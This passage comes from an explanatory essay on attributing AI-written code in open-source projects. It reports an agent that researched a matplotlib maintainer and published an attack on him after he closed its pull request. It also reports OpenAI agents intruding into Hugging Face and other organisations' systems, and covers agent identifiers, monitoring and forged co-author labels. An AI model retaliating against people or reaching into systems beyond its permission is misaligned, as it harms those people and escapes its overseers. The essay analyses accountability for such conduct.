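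Khosravani and Mockus also checked, for each bug fix by a person, who had made the previous commit to the same file. Claude Code had made it only a third as often as its share of the project's commits would predict. But this method leaves out bugs that agents fix, and 55.4% of Claude Code's own commits contained words associated with bug fixes. If developers usually ask Claude to repair its own mistakes, the method misses many of them. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) also found slightly fewer bug-introducing commits in agents' pull requests than in people's, but most of the differences were too small to distinguish from chance.

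Results like these can depend on choices in the analysis. Rahman and colleagues compared how soon developers modified Devin's code and human code across projects, using 22 combinations of methods. When they treated every line as independent, 15 of the 22 showed that developers modified Devin's code sooner. When they allowed for lines in the same repository tending to change together, only 3 did, and comparisons within repositories showed no difference. A modification isn't necessarily a repair, but reverts and bugs also cluster in particular projects, so the same problem affects them.

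Together, these studies provide little evidence that merged agent code is generally more faulty than human code. They are less informative about unmarked work, and about current agents, since Kraishan's pull requests predate August 2025.

### The matplotlib case

In February 2026, an account called crabby-rathbun opened a pull request with a small performance improvement to matplotlib, a widely used Python charting library. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, closed it. According to a Register report listed in the AI Incident Database, he cited a requirement that contributions come from people. The agent behind the account then researched Shambaugh and published an 1,100-word attack on him.

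Identifying the contributor as an agent was fairly easy. Willison (2026), in *12th February 2026*, thought the pull request was clearly AI-generated and pointed to the crustacean emoji on the account's profile, a common theme among OpenClaw users. Shambaugh (2026), in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, reconstructed the account's schedule from its public activity. The account had worked at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, and published the attack eight hours into that stretch. This is good evidence that software was running the account, but it doesn't show whether a person ordered the attack.

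The login record did little to identify the operator because the agent had its own GitHub account. Shambaugh publicly asked the operator to come forward and proposed that anyone claiming to be the operator send him a unique key, then post the same key from one of the agent's accounts. This would prove control of the account, but not the person's identity or what they had told the agent to do.

Someone came forward anonymously as the agent's operator about six days after the attack. According to Shambaugh's follow-up post, the operator called the project a social experiment and said they ran OpenClaw on an isolated virtual machine. They had told the agent to find and fix bugs in scientific software, and when it reported comments, they usually replied with instructions such as "you respond, dont ask me". They denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication.

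Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent acted without instruction or approval, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a person was pretending to be an agent. He had only GitHub's public activity logs, and the operator could have invented the account of the instructions. He found clues to the operator's location but chose not to publish them, so the public still doesn't know who the operator is.

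The agent ran on OpenClaw, but its operator switched between models from several companies so that no single company would see everything the agent did. A marker naming OpenClaw would therefore not have shown which company's model wrote the attack.

### Incidents that OpenAI disclosed

Press coverage of the agent incidents that OpenAI disclosed later in 2026 mostly describes intrusions into other organisations' systems, not contributions to public code. *OpenAI discloses new agent issues, sets up reporting framework* (Gibson, 2026) describes the best-known recent case, in which an agent hacked a system at Hugging Face. Hugging Face hosts public repositories of models and code, but hacking its systems is different from submitting a change to a project. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports four further incidents involving financial, medical and government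 data.

In these cases the company behind the agents is known, unlike the person who ran crabby-rathbun. But outsiders often depended on OpenAI to tell them what its agents had done. By 26 September it had notified more than 100 organisations of "misaligned agent activity" linked to its models (TechSpot, 2026, *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings*). Forlini reports that the company took months to discover or disclose two incidents that it rated critical. When Reuters reported that OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German wiki forum, the company had not disclosed it (MacDonald, 2026, *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*).

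### Is the person who submits the code responsible anyway?

Some people think attributing code to a tool hardly matters, because a person is responsible whatever tool they used. Daniel Feenberg, a reader commenting on Schneier's *Malicious AI* (2026), argued that AI can't take responsibility any more than a typewriter can. The title of AppSec Labs' *AI wrote the code the CVE is still yours* makes the same point to companies. The Linux kernel's sign-off rule and Fedora's policy also put responsibility on the contributor.

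This view has practical advantages, since nobody has to detect an agent to hold Dana responsible for what she submitted, and she can't use Claude as an excuse. Crediting the tool might weaken her sense of responsibility. The Malta Digital Skills and Jobs Platform warns that developers may feel less obliged to defend code against unusual cases if an AI appears to have written it. A project could reduce this risk by requiring a person's name beside the tool's.

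The principle is harder to apply to an unattended agent, but it still gives a reasonable answer in the matplotlib case, since the operator chose to run the agent with little supervision and left it running for days after the attack. A comment from the agent's account argued that the operator was less responsible because the corrective guidance came only after the incident. This is a weak defence for someone who had told the agent to respond without asking. But Shambaugh couldn't hold the operator to account without knowing their name, so the operator's identity mattered much more here than the tool's.

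Knowing the tool is more useful when one model makes the same mistake in many projects. This was one of the kernel project's reasons for naming the model in its trailer. Suppose a model version tends to omit a security check and has done so in 500 commits. If markers identified all 500, maintainers could review each one. If only 28.4% had markers, as in the formal-proof repository, a search would find 142 and miss 358. Since most markers omit the model, the search would also return many commits by unaffected versions.

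Maintainers don't always need attribution to find other instances of a flaw. If the flaw leaves a recognisable pattern, they can search for that pattern in all code, including code written by humans. Markers of AI authorship help more when a flaw is hard to recognise automatically. They could also help the companies that build coding agents find recurring faults. In Georgia Tech's *Bad Vibes*, Zhao argues that widespread use of these tools calls for a "feedback loop".

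### Copyright and licences

Attribution could also matter if an agent reproduces code from another project without following its licence. The code's owner can object whether a person or an agent copied it, so marking the change as an agent's work wouldn't excuse the project. But if the same agent had copied code elsewhere, such markers would help maintainers decide which other changes to check.

A different problem arises when the code is new but nobody owns it. US copyright requires a human author, and the Copyright Office concluded in January 2025 that prompts alone generally don't make someone the author of a model's output. If Claude wrote a function from a one-line request, the project might have no copyright in that function and so be unable to enforce its licence against someone who copied only that part. Other countries may treat the same code differently.

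Dana's own corrections and her creative arrangement of the code might still be protected. A record of who typed or generated each line would be better evidence of this than a co-author trailer, but it wouldn't show how much creative control Dana had over the result.

### Identifiers tied to an operator

After the attack, Shambaugh called for rules to identify AI agents, trace their owners and make operators liable, and said platforms should be required to enforce them. Researchers had already proposed parts of such a system. In *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), Alan Chan and colleagues considered agent identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs. Their later paper, *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), proposes giving each running instance of a system, such as a single chat session, an ID linked to information for people who deal with that instance. One reason it gives is that, after an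 incident, an investigator may not know whom to investigate or whom to contact to shut the system down.

On GitHub, this could work like vehicle registration. An agent's account would display a number, and the platform would keep the operator's verified name private unless a serious complaint justified releasing it. Shambaugh could then have asked GitHub on the first day to contact the operator. An investigator would still need the agent's logs to find out whether the operator had ordered the attack.

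Privacy is a serious objection, because many open-source contributors use pseudonyms, some for their own safety, and a leak could expose them. Whoever issued the identifiers could also decide who may run an agent. Evasion is probably the biggest practical problem. Someone can run an open-weight model on their own computer and submit its work through a personal account, as many developers already do with commercial agents. A platform would have to detect the agent before it could demand an identifier, and detectors are not reliable enough for that.

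A narrower rule could cover only accounts that openly operate as agents. It would have applied to crabby-rathbun, but would also give future operators a reason to make their agents' accounts look human.

### When a label blames the wrong contributor

A wrong label can do more harm than a missing one if people use it to assign blame. In *Agents on the Patch Path*, the search for commit trailers naming the agent Devin also matched two people with that first name. One of them had contributed to commits cited by 32 advisories. Without a manual check, the agent would have appeared in about 36 advisories instead of 3. These commits were mostly fixes, so the agent would have received undeserved credit. In a search for the causes of vulnerabilities, the same error would have led people to blame the agent for someone else's mistakes.

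The false Copilot trailers that Visual Studio Code added in April 2026 could have this effect. The radar's published count ends before then, but a later scan could trace a vulnerability to a commit that Dana wrote by hand but that carries Copilot's name. The language model would check whether the commit caused the flaw, but not whether Copilot wrote it.

Someone could also forge a label. A contributor who plants a back door could add Claude as a co-author to make it look like a model's mistake, or enter Omar's name as the author. The platform's login record would still show which account pushed the commit, though the attacker might have stolen that account. An identifier tied to a verified operator would be harder to forge than a co-author trailer, but investigators would have more reason to trust it, so a thief who obtained one could shift the blame more convincingly.
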